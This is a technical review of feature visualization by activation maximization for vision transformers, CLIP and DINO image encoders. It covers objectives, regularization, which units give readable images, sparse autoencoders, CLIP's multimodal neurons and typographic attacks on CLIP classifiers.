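# Feature Visualization for Vision Transformers, CLIP and Large Image Models

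## How activation maximization works, and the models it is now applied to

Feature visualization is a way to find out what a part of an image-recognition network, called a unit, responds to. A unit can be a neuron, a group of neurons, or one of the network's final scores. In a process called activation maximization, a computer starts from an image of random noise and changes it in small steps until the unit responds strongly. A person then looks at the resulting image. If it is full of something like dog fur, the unit probably has to do with dog fur.

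Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea of activation maximization in 2009, and most of the notable papers that followed focused largely on removing noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) presented a recipe that gave readable pictures throughout a whole network. The network was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers have since moved on to vision transformers, the image encoders of CLIP and the self-supervised DINO models, and the same recipe gives much worse pictures for many of these.

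### The objective and the loop

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the problem in its usual form:

```
x* = arg max over x of [ L(x) − λ R(x) ]
```

Here x is an image, L(x) is the unit's activation on it, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a photograph. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is therefore higher for speckled images.

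L can be, for example, the activation of one neuron at one position or of a whole channel, meaning the same filter at every position in the image. Olah and colleagues made most of their pictures with the channel objective. For a class such as "white shark", one can maximize either the probability that the classifier gives to the class or its logit, the raw score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Logits gave Olah and colleagues better images. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is to push down the scores of all the other classes, though they also thought softmax might be hard to optimize through.

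The optimization works because a neural network is differentiable with respect to its input. One run goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Pass it through the network as far as the unit, and read the activation.
3. Run backpropagation down to the image. This gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values.
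4. Subtract the gradient of the penalty, multiply what is left by a small step size and add it to the image.
5. Return to step 2 with the new image, some hundreds or thousands of times.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights, and activation maximization does the reverse.

The argument for optimizing an image is that it separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear alongside it, which searching a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most (its top-activating examples) does not. But one run gives only one extreme example. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet whose optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images at once, with an extra term that pushed the images apart, some had no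 eyes, and the common element was fur. The top-activating photographs also pointed to fur, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Even where the technique worked well, a single optimized image could mislead, and checking it against real photographs was part of the method.

### Why plain ascent gives noise, and the recipe that worked

With no penalty or other constraint, the loop above produces an image full of fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays. Training shapes the network's behaviour on that fraction, but gradient ascent can produce images outside it. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. They also trace some of the patterns to strided convolutions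 (filters that skip positions) and pooling operations (which merge neighbouring positions), each of which creates a checkerboard in the gradient as it passes back to the image. They say they do not fully understand the other causes.

Every remedy narrows the set of images that the search can reach, some more than others. Penalizing high frequencies is a weak restriction, which removes noise but also discourages real edges. A strong restriction is to search only among the outputs of a generative model that makes realistic images. The results look like photographs, but it is unclear how much of each picture comes from the unit and how much from the generator. The 2017 recipe falls between these in strength and has two main parts.

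The first is the Fourier parameterization. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow gradients of brightness to the finest grain, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of these waves. Olah and colleagues optimized the wave coefficients in place of the pixels. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, the image is

```
x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)
```

where z holds the coefficients, w is a fixed set of weights that are larger for low frequencies, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The optimizer changes z. Because of w, a step of a given size in z moves the broad shapes of the image a lot and the fine grain only a little. Olah and colleagues also transformed the colour channels, whose values rise and fall together in photographs, so that the optimizer could treat them as independent.

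This change of coordinates, called preconditioning, still allows high frequencies. It leaves the best images unchanged but changes which of them gradient ascent moves towards. Olah and colleagues could not tell for certain whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different solutions, but they found that it reduces high-frequency patterns even with every other safeguard turned off.

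The second part is a set of random augmentations. Each step padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 and cropped the padding before passing the image to the network. Patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment lose their effect after a shift or rotation, so over many steps the gradient updates build up only patterns that still work after these changes. The run took 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.05.

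The results on GoogLeNet were good enough to show how features progress through the layers. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short post announcing the article, describes edges in the first layers, followed by textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

### One image through a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which applied the transformer architecture of language models to images with as few changes as possible. Visualization papers often use ViT-B/16, where "B" stands for the Base size and 16 is the side length of an image patch in pixels.

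The model cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches and flattens each patch into a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each list into a vector of width 768, called the patch token. The list and the token have the same length only by coincidence at this size. The model puts one extra learned vector, the class or CLS token, in front of the 196 patch tokens, then adds to each of the 197 tokens a learned vector that marks its position. From here on, the model has no built-in information about which patches are neighbours except what training put into those position vectors.

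The 197 tokens then go through 12 blocks, and each block has two stages. The first is self-attention, where tokens exchange information. It has 12 heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of one token with the keys of all 197, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the sum of the values under those weights:

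```
A = softmax(q kᵀ / √64),   output = A v
```

A token whose query matches a patch's key therefore receives that patch's value, however far away the patch is. The model joins the outputs of the 12 heads back into 768 numbers, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the input token.

The second stage is the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the nonlinear function GELU, compresses the result back to 768 numbers and again adds them to the token. The 3,072 values just after the GELU are the block's feed-forward neurons, so the model has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of them. Both stages only add to the token, so one can think of it as a running total that every block reads from and writes to. Interpretability researchers call this total the residual stream.

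After the last block, a linear layer uses only the CLS token to compute a logit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A visualization objective can target many parts of the network, including queries, keys, values, the residual stream, feed-forward neurons and logits. A feed-forward neuron has a separate value at each token, much as a convolutional channel has a value at each position. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) maximizes the sum of those values over the patches.

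An early neuron in a ViT can in principle depend on the whole image, because attention connects all patches from the first block on. In GoogLeNet, a neuron in an early convolutional layer can depend only on a small window of the image, because the filters are small.

### CLIP and the DINO family

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captions instead of the labels used to train the 2020 ViT. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to output vectors in one shared space. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, with N = 32,768, and scores all N × N combinations of image and text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Training raises the similarity of the N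 true pairs and lowers it for the rest. CLIP can then classify images without any labelled examples by encoding a phrase for each class and picking the phrase whose vector lies closest to the image's. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet without using its 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues trained five image encoders of the ResNet type and three vision transformers, which makes CLIP useful for comparing the two architectures under the same training. Because a CLIP encoder has no fixed list of class logits, one visualizes a class by maximizing the similarity between the image and a phrase.

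DINO trains without labels or text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, cut two large crops and several small ones from each image and feed them to two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them and learns to match its output for one crop to the teacher's output for another. The teacher receives no gradient; its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could learn to give the same output for every image, which Caron and colleagues prevent with two simple operations on the teacher's output, centering and sharpening. The trained model's attention maps trace the outlines of objects, although its training data included no outlines. DINOv2 kept this objective and, according to *Two Global Crops Suffice*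 (2026), added a second one that hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's features at those positions.

DINOv3, from August 2025, is notable mostly for its scale. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a model of 6.7 billion parameters on a curated set of 1,689 million images, which they selected from about 17 billion on public Instagram posts and mixed with other datasets such as ImageNet. Long training damaged the patch features, which matters to anyone who studies patch tokens. Classification kept improving, but after about 200,000 iterations the model got worse at segmentation, the task of labelling each region of an image, because the patch features had lost their connection to their own locations in the image. To fix this, they added a loss called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image close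 to those in an earlier copy of the model. They then distilled the large model into smaller ones, which most people use. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of vision models on ultrasound images, uses four of these as strong general-purpose baselines.

The models vary widely in size. The figures in the first three rows are from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, and those in the last two are from Siméoni and colleagues.

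| Model | Blocks | Token width | Feed-forward width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 86 million |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 307 million |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 632 million |
| DINOv2, ViT-giant | 40 | 1,536 | 4,096 | 1.1 billion |
| DINOv3, ViT-7B | 40 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 6.7 billion |

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Widths of this kind are small compared with the number of different things a model must be able to represent. Even in GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and they took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to study. The alternative is to study directions. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a point in a d-dimensional space, where each neuron is an axis and a combination of neurons is a direction. Olah and colleagues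 found that random directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than the axes.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two neurons can store three concepts as arrows of length 1 in the plane, at 30, 150 and 270 degrees, so that any two are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, a reading along its own arrow gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. The layer can therefore store all three almost without loss, as long as they rarely occur together. But the second neuron, the vertical axis, rises by 0.5 for both the first and second concepts, so gradient ascent on this neuron may produce an image of either concept or a blend of both. Ghiasi and colleagues similarly attribute their own worst pictures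 to more than 768 features sharing 768 dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the arrows. It is a small second network that researchers train on the stored activations of one layer of the model under study. In a common form, for an activation vector a, it computes

```
f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)
â = D f + b
```

and training makes â as close to a as possible while keeping most entries of f at zero, for instance by adding a penalty on their sum. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero; W, D, b and c are learned. The list f is much longer than a, often by a factor of ten or more, and each column of D is a direction in the layer's activation space. An SAE feature is one such direction together with its entry in f, which gives the strength of the feature on a particular input. One can use that entry as the unit in activation maximization like any other. Whether the directions that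 come out are the ones the model really uses is a separate matter, since the SAE's training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active entries.

### What a failed visualization looks like

Fel and colleagues ran the 2017 recipe on the "white shark" logit of newer classifiers, including a ViT. On GoogLeNet, one would expect the resulting image to show fins, teeth or at least grey skin against blue water. On the newer models, they report, fine high-frequency texture covers the whole image and makes it uninterpretable, however many augmentations one adds. Another common flaw is a small motif repeated across the image. In such cases, the optimizer can still be increasing the activation even though the image is useless.

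Ghiasi and colleagues got the same kind of failure when they maximized queries, keys and values in ViT-B/16. Successful visualizations change with depth, from textures in the early blocks to whole objects in the late ones, but theirs showed high-frequency patterns that looked alike in early and deep blocks.

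## Vision transformer units: which components give readable images

Ghiasi and colleagues got readable images from feed-forward neurons with the same procedure that failed on queries, keys and values, so the choice of unit can decide whether the technique works on a vision transformer. Each component also has a separate value at each of the 197 tokens, so one has to pick a token or combine several.

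### The objective behind the readable images

If f_p(x) is the value of one feed-forward neuron at patch p for image x, Ghiasi and colleagues look for

```
x* = arg max over x of Σ_k [ Σ_p f_p(a_k(x)) − λ TV(a_k(x)) ]
```

where each a_k is a random augmentation, TV is total variation and λ is 0.00005. The minus sign is a correction, since Ghiasi and colleagues print a plus. Under an arg max a plus would reward speckled images, and their text describes total variation as a penalty. A plus is right only in code that minimizes the negative of the activation, so anyone who reimplements the formula should check which way their optimizer runs.

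Each step makes eight augmented copies of the image. Each copy is shifted by up to 32 pixels in each direction, its colour values are rescaled by a random factor, a random offset is added to each colour channel, and random noise is added to every pixel. Ghiasi and colleagues call the added noise Gaussian smoothing. It smooths the objective rather than the image, because a pattern has to work on average over many noisy copies. The noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 and fades to zero by the end of the run, which takes 400 steps and at most 90 seconds on one graphics card. The recipe leaves out the Fourier parameterization of 2017, so only total variation and the augmentations suppress high frequencies.

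Because the objective is a sum over patches, optimization can increase activation in any patch, and the feature may fill the whole image. The image then shows what the neuron responds to, but gives little indication of how much of a real photograph activates it. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore show each optimized image beside the ImageNet photograph that activates the neuron most and a map of the neuron's values over that photograph's patches. For one neuron in block 5, the optimized image looked like gravel. The top photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map was bright on the pebbles and dark on the lizard.

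A neuron in block 6 responded to the grass and snow around a wolf, not to the wolf. This suggested that vision transformers use backgrounds, and Ghiasi and colleagues tested the idea without visualization. They masked out the box around the labelled object in ImageNet images and counted how often the right class was still among the model's top five guesses. ViT-B/16 kept 31.6 percent of its normal accuracy, compared with 18.7 percent for the convolutional ResNet-50. In this case, at least, the pictures led to a hypothesis that the experiment supported.

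### Width, or the nonlinearity

Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesize that width explains the gap between components, because superposition crowds the 768 numbers of a token while the 3,072 feed-forward neurons have room to keep concepts fairly separate. This fits a result in their appendix, where they maximized the vectors that enter the attention layers, which are essentially the residual stream. The images were roughly meaningful in early blocks and entangled in deep blocks. They think this is because early blocks have few features to store and deep blocks have many.

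They also visualized 38 pretrained models, including DeiT (a ViT trained with a method that needs less data), Swin (which restricts attention to windows of the image) and ConViT (which builds a convolution-like bias into attention). This is good evidence that feed-forward units give readable images in more than one network. But readers have to judge the galleries by eye, without scores or independent raters. The galleries also provide little evidence about whether queries and keys give worse images in all those models.

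Width is not the only thing that sets feed-forward neurons apart. An attention head uses its queries and keys only through their dot product. If R is a rotation of the head's 64-dimensional space, then

```
(R q) · (R k) = q · k
```

so one could rotate all the head's queries and keys together and the model would compute exactly the same outputs. Nothing in the architecture makes a concept line up with the 17th number of a query instead of some mixture of all 64. The same holds for the values and, apart from a small restriction that comes from layer normalization, for the residual stream, because the model reads and writes them through linear maps that can absorb a rotation. The GELU removes this freedom. It acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately, so rotating them first would change the result. A single feed-forward neuron is thus a distinct step in the computation, while a single coordinate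 of a query is one arbitrary axis among many. Training could still favour some axes, but the architecture does not require it.

| Component of a ViT-B/16 block | Numbers per token | Does a nonlinearity act on each number separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys or values | 768 (12 heads × 64) | No |
| Head outputs | 768 (12 heads × 64) | No |
| Residual stream | 768 | No |
| Feed-forward neurons | 3,072 | Yes, the GELU |

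Both properties change in the same row, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The extra width also adds no information by itself, because the 3,072 numbers entering the GELU are a linear function of 768 others.

Two experiments that Ghiasi and colleagues did not run would separate the explanations. The first is to train a ViT whose feed-forward layer has only 768 neurons. If width explains the difference, its neurons should give images as bad as those from queries, and if the nonlinearity does, they should stay fairly readable. The second is to keep the 3,072 neurons and maximize random directions in their activation space, which preserves the width but not the alignment with the special axes.

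### Residual coordinates

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treated each of the 768 coordinates of the token vectors between blocks as the transformer's counterpart of a convolutional channel. They maximized one coordinate, aggregated over all tokens, for 1,000 steps using the Fourier parameterization and random augmentations. They applied the same method to ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks.

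Zhu and Cangelosi show ViT images from layers 1 to 5. The first two layers gave fine periodic dots, lines and stripes, the next two gave more structured groupings, and layer 5 gave complex patterns that spread over the whole image. They interpret this as a progression towards object-level concepts, though they also write that ViT features are harder for people to read than convolutional ones. Ghiasi and colleagues also got roughly meaningful images from the residual stream in early layers, but their method failed in deep blocks, which Zhu and Cangelosi's images do not cover.

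Residual coordinates are generally hard to trust because the stream can be in superposition, as Karayalçin et al. note in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026). Suppose its feature directions were random unit vectors in 768 dimensions. Each would have a typical component of 1/√768, or about 0.036, along any given axis, and about half of the components would be positive. Maximizing one coordinate would then push the optimizer to activate thousands of unrelated features slightly, in whatever mixture raises that coordinate most. Real feature directions are not random, so the actual mixture is probably less extreme, but some mixing should be expected wherever the model has no reason to align features with axes. The usual workaround is to maximize SAE features instead.

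Another drawback of residual coordinates is that they accumulate across layers. Coordinate 300 after block 5 is the sum of everything the patch embedding and blocks 1 to 5 wrote there, so an image for it partly reflects the earlier blocks. Ghiasi and colleagues observe that images for the same coordinate in different layers can look alike for this reason. Maximizing only what block 5 adds would at least make the image specific to that block.

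The two studies do not establish which component gives more readable images. Zhu and Cangelosi did not try feed-forward neurons, and they used a different parameterization, augmentations and number of steps from Ghiasi and colleagues, so any of these could explain a difference between the images. The most direct evidence is the comparison within the 2022 study, where the same method gave poor images on deep attention inputs and good ones on feed-forward neurons.

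### Head outputs and logits

Neither study visualized the output of an attention head. Its 64 coordinates have the same rotational freedom as the values that go into it, so it would probably cause similar trouble. Maximizing the length of the 64-number vector would avoid the choice of axis, but would count every concept the head passes on equally. The optimizer would also have to put the right content in some patches while shaping the queries and keys so that the chosen token attends to them.

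A class logit is a more promising target than a single dimension of the final CLS token. It is a weighted sum of the token's 768 dimensions, so it is a direction in the same space, but training has tied it to a label that people can check the image against. Zhu and Cangelosi maximized the logits for "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" in all four of their networks. They report red and black spots, orange and black wings, and clustered yellow-green shapes, respectively, in every network including the ViT. The ViT's images were more abstract and diffuse than the others and lacked clear boundaries.

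This result is better than the one Fel and colleagues got for "white shark" on a ViT, where texture covered the whole image. The classes may explain some of the difference, because people can recognize a ladybug or a pineapple from a repeated coloured pattern, while recognizing a shark depends much more on its outline. Without a shared set of classes and a common score, we can't tell how much of the difference is real.

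Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that self-attention makes the ViT's images diffuse. They also see a trend with network size: their ViT has 86 million parameters, while MobileNet, the smallest convolutional network, has 4.2 million. The four networks differ in both architecture and size, so the data cannot distinguish these explanations.

Their last experiment shows a limit of logits as targets, since a logit can rise enough to change the model's answer without producing anything that a person would recognize as the class. They started from a photograph and raised the logit of a wrong class for 30 steps, keeping every pixel within 0.05 of its original value for the ViT and 0.01 for ResNet50V2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models then gave the wrong class, though the photographs looked almost unchanged. The changes to the ViT's input formed a grid-like pattern that was absent or weaker for ResNet50V2,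 and Zhu and Cangelosi think the cause may be the way the ViT cuts images into patches.

### Are feed-forward neurons cleaner?

Later researchers have often chosen feed-forward neurons without testing that choice again. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, inspected only the feed-forward layers of their ViTs because of the 2022 result. They did not use the accompanying visualization method, because one of its steps "seems hard to justify".

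*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) comes closest to a quantitative test of the width argument. It scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. For each unit, an image-similarity model is given photographs that activate the unit strongly and weakly, then picks which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The score is the average probability of a correct choice, so 0.5 is chance. Units in relatively wide layers scored higher. The correlation between width and score was 0.94 (0.70 by rank) for convolutional and linear layers, grouped into five bins by width, but only 0.41 for batch normalization layers.

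This agrees with the dimension argument, but there are only five bins, and Zimmermann and colleagues warn that other properties, such as a layer's depth, may vary with its width. The scores also come from photographs, not optimized images. The study does not compare components within a ViT, such as residual coordinates and feed-forward neurons. It is also unclear which ViT layers were tested, because the paper describes the units as linear layers in each attention head but also states that it follows the 2023 study, which used the feed-forward layers.

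*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a blind test of raw neurons and SAE features in a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2. Raters scored 640 randomly drawn visualizations per layer as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not interpretable (0). The visualizations were top-activating photographs and patches because, according to a footnote, optimized images tend to be less interpretable in ViTs. Some raters were the researchers, and 16 were students with no background in the field. Both groups rated the raw neurons clearly lower than the SAE features in every layer. The raw neurons are apparently coordinates of the residual stream, since the SAEs take that as input. If so, this is decent evidence that single residual coordinates are poor units. The test included no feed-forward neurons, so it does not show whether they are better.

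The newest evidence on feed-forward neurons is mixed. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied vision models of roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters, including OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They ran 50,000 generated images through pairs of independently trained models and identified "Rosetta neurons", which are pairs of neurons, one from each model, that are each other's closest match. The number of Rosetta neurons grows in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. As the total rises 15-fold, from 40,000 to 600,000, the share of Rosetta neurons therefore falls to between a quarter and a half of its starting value.

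They then gave GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for samples of OpenCLIP neurons, with maps of where each neuron was active, and asked whether the neuron responded to one coherent thing. As the models grew, the share judged coherent rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. Dravid and colleagues caution that such judgments show relative trends only. Still, the result means that not all feed-forward neurons are readable, and in a large model a randomly chosen one probably belongs to the less readable majority. If ten random neurons in a very large model all give muddled images, the problem may be the neurons and not the optimizer.

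Dravid and colleagues explain their finding with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most important features get neurons nearly to themselves and the rest share. More neurons give more cleanly represented features, which fits the dimension argument, but the number of clean features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. Suppose the same rule held between two layers of one network, which Dravid and colleagues do not claim. With a power of 0.6, a layer of 3,072 units would have 4^0.6, or about 2.3, times as many clean units as a layer of 768. Because the wider layer has four times as many units in total, a randomly chosen unit in it would be less likely to be clean. Width alone would then not explain why feed-forward neurons gave the better images, and the nonlinearity would be the more likely cause. None of these studies tests this directly by rating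 optimized images for residual coordinates, feed-forward neurons and random directions from the same blocks of one ViT.

### Which tokens to read

The other choice is where to read the unit. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) describes how a feed-forward neuron at one patch can depend on the rest of the image only through attention. Attention can connect patches from the first block on, but Ghiasi and colleagues were surprised to find that the neurons stay local, as the map of the gravel neuron showed.

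They tested this by masking. For each neuron, they took the photographs that activated it most and called a patch active if the neuron's value there was above 0.5. They painted all inactive patches black, then painted over a growing percentage of the active ones and counted how many patches stayed active. If each patch's activation depends mostly on that patch, the count should fall in a straight line, and it did in every layer except the last.

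Ghiasi and colleagues ran two further experiments on ViT-B/16. In the first, they let the patch tokens attend only to one another in blocks 1 to 11, then inserted a CLS token before block 12. They had computed this token by running the model without any image patches, so it was identical for all images and could receive information from the image only in block 12. In the second, they ran the model normally but applied its final classification layer, which normally takes the CLS token as input, to individual patch tokens without retraining it.

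| ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet validation set | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 84.20 | 97.16 |
| CLS token isolated until the last block | 78.61 | 94.18 |
| Classification layer on one patch token, average over patches | 75.75 | 90.99 |
| Classification layer on one patch token, best patch | 80.16 | 95.65 |

The CLS token can thus collect most of the information needed for classification in one block, and after that block almost any patch token can replace it. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last block works like a learned average over the image, and that afterwards all tokens hold roughly the same information. The second conclusion is slightly too strong, because two tokens can lead to the same class while differing in much else. The 5.6-point loss with an isolated CLS token also suggests that the earlier blocks contribute something to it.

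This makes the CLS token a doubtful target for activation maximization before the last block, since the model may be storing little about the image there. Patch tokens are the natural choice in blocks 1 to 11. The choice matters much less in block 12, because attention has already mixed the tokens before they reach the feed-forward neurons. A neuron for shopping carts in that block was active almost evenly across the whole photograph. These results come from one supervised model. The training objectives of DINOv2 and DINOv3 also act on individual patches, so their last blocks may well keep local information that ViT-B/16 discards.

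The sum over all patch tokens is a better default target than a single token because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary position and every patch contributes to the gradient. However, it suits some early features badly. The 2025 study with the blind ratings found SAE features in early layers that are active only in particular rows, columns or patches, whatever the image shows. For these features, the sum consists mostly of tokens where they can't respond, so a single token in the right place is a better target. The same study found a first-layer detector for L-shaped corners that responds only when the corner fits inside one patch. Random shifts of up to 32 pixels move such a corner across the borders between 16-pixel patches at most steps, so the usual augmentations make the pattern harder to visualize. Shifting by multiples of 16 pixels would keep the corner in place relative to the grid,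 but it wouldn't reduce noise that lines up with the same grid.

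## CLIP image encoders with ResNet and transformer backbones

CLIP learns from captions that mention people, places and moods as well as objects, so a unit in its image encoder can respond to several things that look nothing alike. This is awkward for a technique that produces one picture per unit. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah et al., 2021) addresses this problem in CLIP's ResNet encoders by changing the visualization objective.

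### Neurons of a CLIP ResNet

They examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, focusing on the mid-sized RN50x4. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes this model as a ResNet-50 scaled up four times. Its last convolutional layer has about 2,560 neurons, counting each channel as one neuron. For each neuron, they looked at optimized images, the top-activating examples from a dataset, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images.

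They sorted a sample of 50 neurons by hand and called 76 percent interpretable, 18 percent polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things) but with readable parts, and 6 percent uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval for the interpretable share is 64 to 88 percent. They judged the neurons using all the evidence together, so we can't tell how often an optimized image alone would have been enough.

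Neuron 244 of RN50x4 is the best-known example. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character, and a picture of the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a person detector in GoogLeNet, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The CLIP image encoder receives only pixels, so it must have learned to recognize at least some written words.

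Optimized images and top-activating examples both show the extreme of a neuron's range, so Goh and colleagues also studied lower activations. They found a neuron that responds to Donald Trump in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activate it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. More than 90 percent of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures and campaign slogans. Photographs of Mike Pence activated it more weakly, and photographs of Martin Luther King lowered its activation to about 4 standard deviations below zero.

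A neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its much more common medium activations came mostly from the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Activation maximization would probably produce the flags and names, so someone who relied on it would miss most of what the neuron does on ordinary images.

### Steering the picture towards one facet

Ordinary activation maximization works badly on such neurons. The optimized image may combine several of the neuron's subjects into something nonsensical, or show one and leave out the rest. Faceted feature visualization lets the researcher choose a theme, such as faces, text, logos, architecture, indoor scenes or nature.

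The researcher first collects images of the theme and trains a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell them from other photographs using the activations of a lower layer. If g(x) is the vector of those activations, f is the rest of the network up to the neuron, and w is the probe's weight vector, the new objective is

```
f(g(x)) + wᵀ ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )
```

The first term is the neuron's activation. The second rewards images whose lower-layer activations match the theme and also contribute to the neuron. The gradient enforces the second condition. For example, if a lower-layer unit has activation 3 and a probe weight of 2 for faces, then without the gradient it would add 6 to the objective whether or not the neuron uses it, so the optimizer could just draw a face. With the gradient, the unit adds 3 if the neuron's gradient with respect to it is 0.5, and nothing if that gradient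 is zero. Goh and colleagues tried leaving out the gradient and report far worse images, which they explain in the same way.

Researchers still choose the theme. The probe is partly responsible for the face in the face facet of an emotion neuron, so the face isn't evidence that the neuron responds to faces, though its expression may be informative. For the overview of neuron families, the researchers also chose whichever image, regular or faceted, best illustrated each neuron. The evidence for the labels comes from the top-activating examples and rendered words.

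CLIP allows one more check, because its text encoder can score captions against a neuron. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* treats the match between image and caption as approximately bilinear in the image neurons and the text embedding, which makes it possible to fix a neuron and search for the caption that maximizes the match. Because text is discrete, the search changes words and keeps changes that improve the match, instead of following a gradient. For a neuron labelled "sleepy", the search found captions about sleeping and falling asleep, though the displayed captions were hand-picked from 28 results.

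### What the typographic attacks added

An optimized image for a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers had to look up to learn that it was the title of a South African television drama. Letters in a CLIP visualization can be what the unit responds to, whereas in a visualization of an ImageNet classifier they would usually be an artifact.

Goh and colleagues tested this on whole photographs. They wrote a word at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet validation images and counted how often a linear classifier on RN50x4's features switched to a chosen class. Before the attack, the classifier was right on 74.2 percent of the images. In one example, it classified a chihuahua with "pizza" written over it as a pizza, with a probability of 83.7 percent.

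| Text written on the photo | Target class | Share of pixels changed (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44 | 46.5 |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99 | 36.4 |

They found "shark" by trying short class names, but found the other three by searching for neurons that respond to text. One neuron for piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. Studying single neurons therefore led to predictions about how the classifier would behave on photographs that nobody had optimized, which a collection of pictures can't provide on its own.

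The attack does not isolate the neuron's effect, because writing on a photograph changes many activations at once. Goh and colleagues came closer to a causal test with emotion words. They ran the encoder on a blank image, raised the activation of the neuron that seemed to contribute most to a word, and confirmed that the match with that word increased. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later showed that intervening on neurons in a language model trained only on text, then given images to caption, could remove concepts from the captions. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found neurons that respond to one concept in both image and text tokens. The models in these two papers receive words as tokens, whereas CLIP's image encoder has to recognize them from pixels.

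### Concept features in CLIP-trained vision transformers

Ghiasi and colleagues applied their feed-forward method unchanged to CLIP-trained ViTs and found features that they did not see in ViTs trained as classifiers. One feature in layer 10, which they labelled "morbidity", had an optimized image resembling skulls beside tombstones, and its top ImageNet photographs included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Another, which they labelled "music", had an optimized image showing a disco ball, and its top photographs showed boomboxes, speakers, a record player and a performer.

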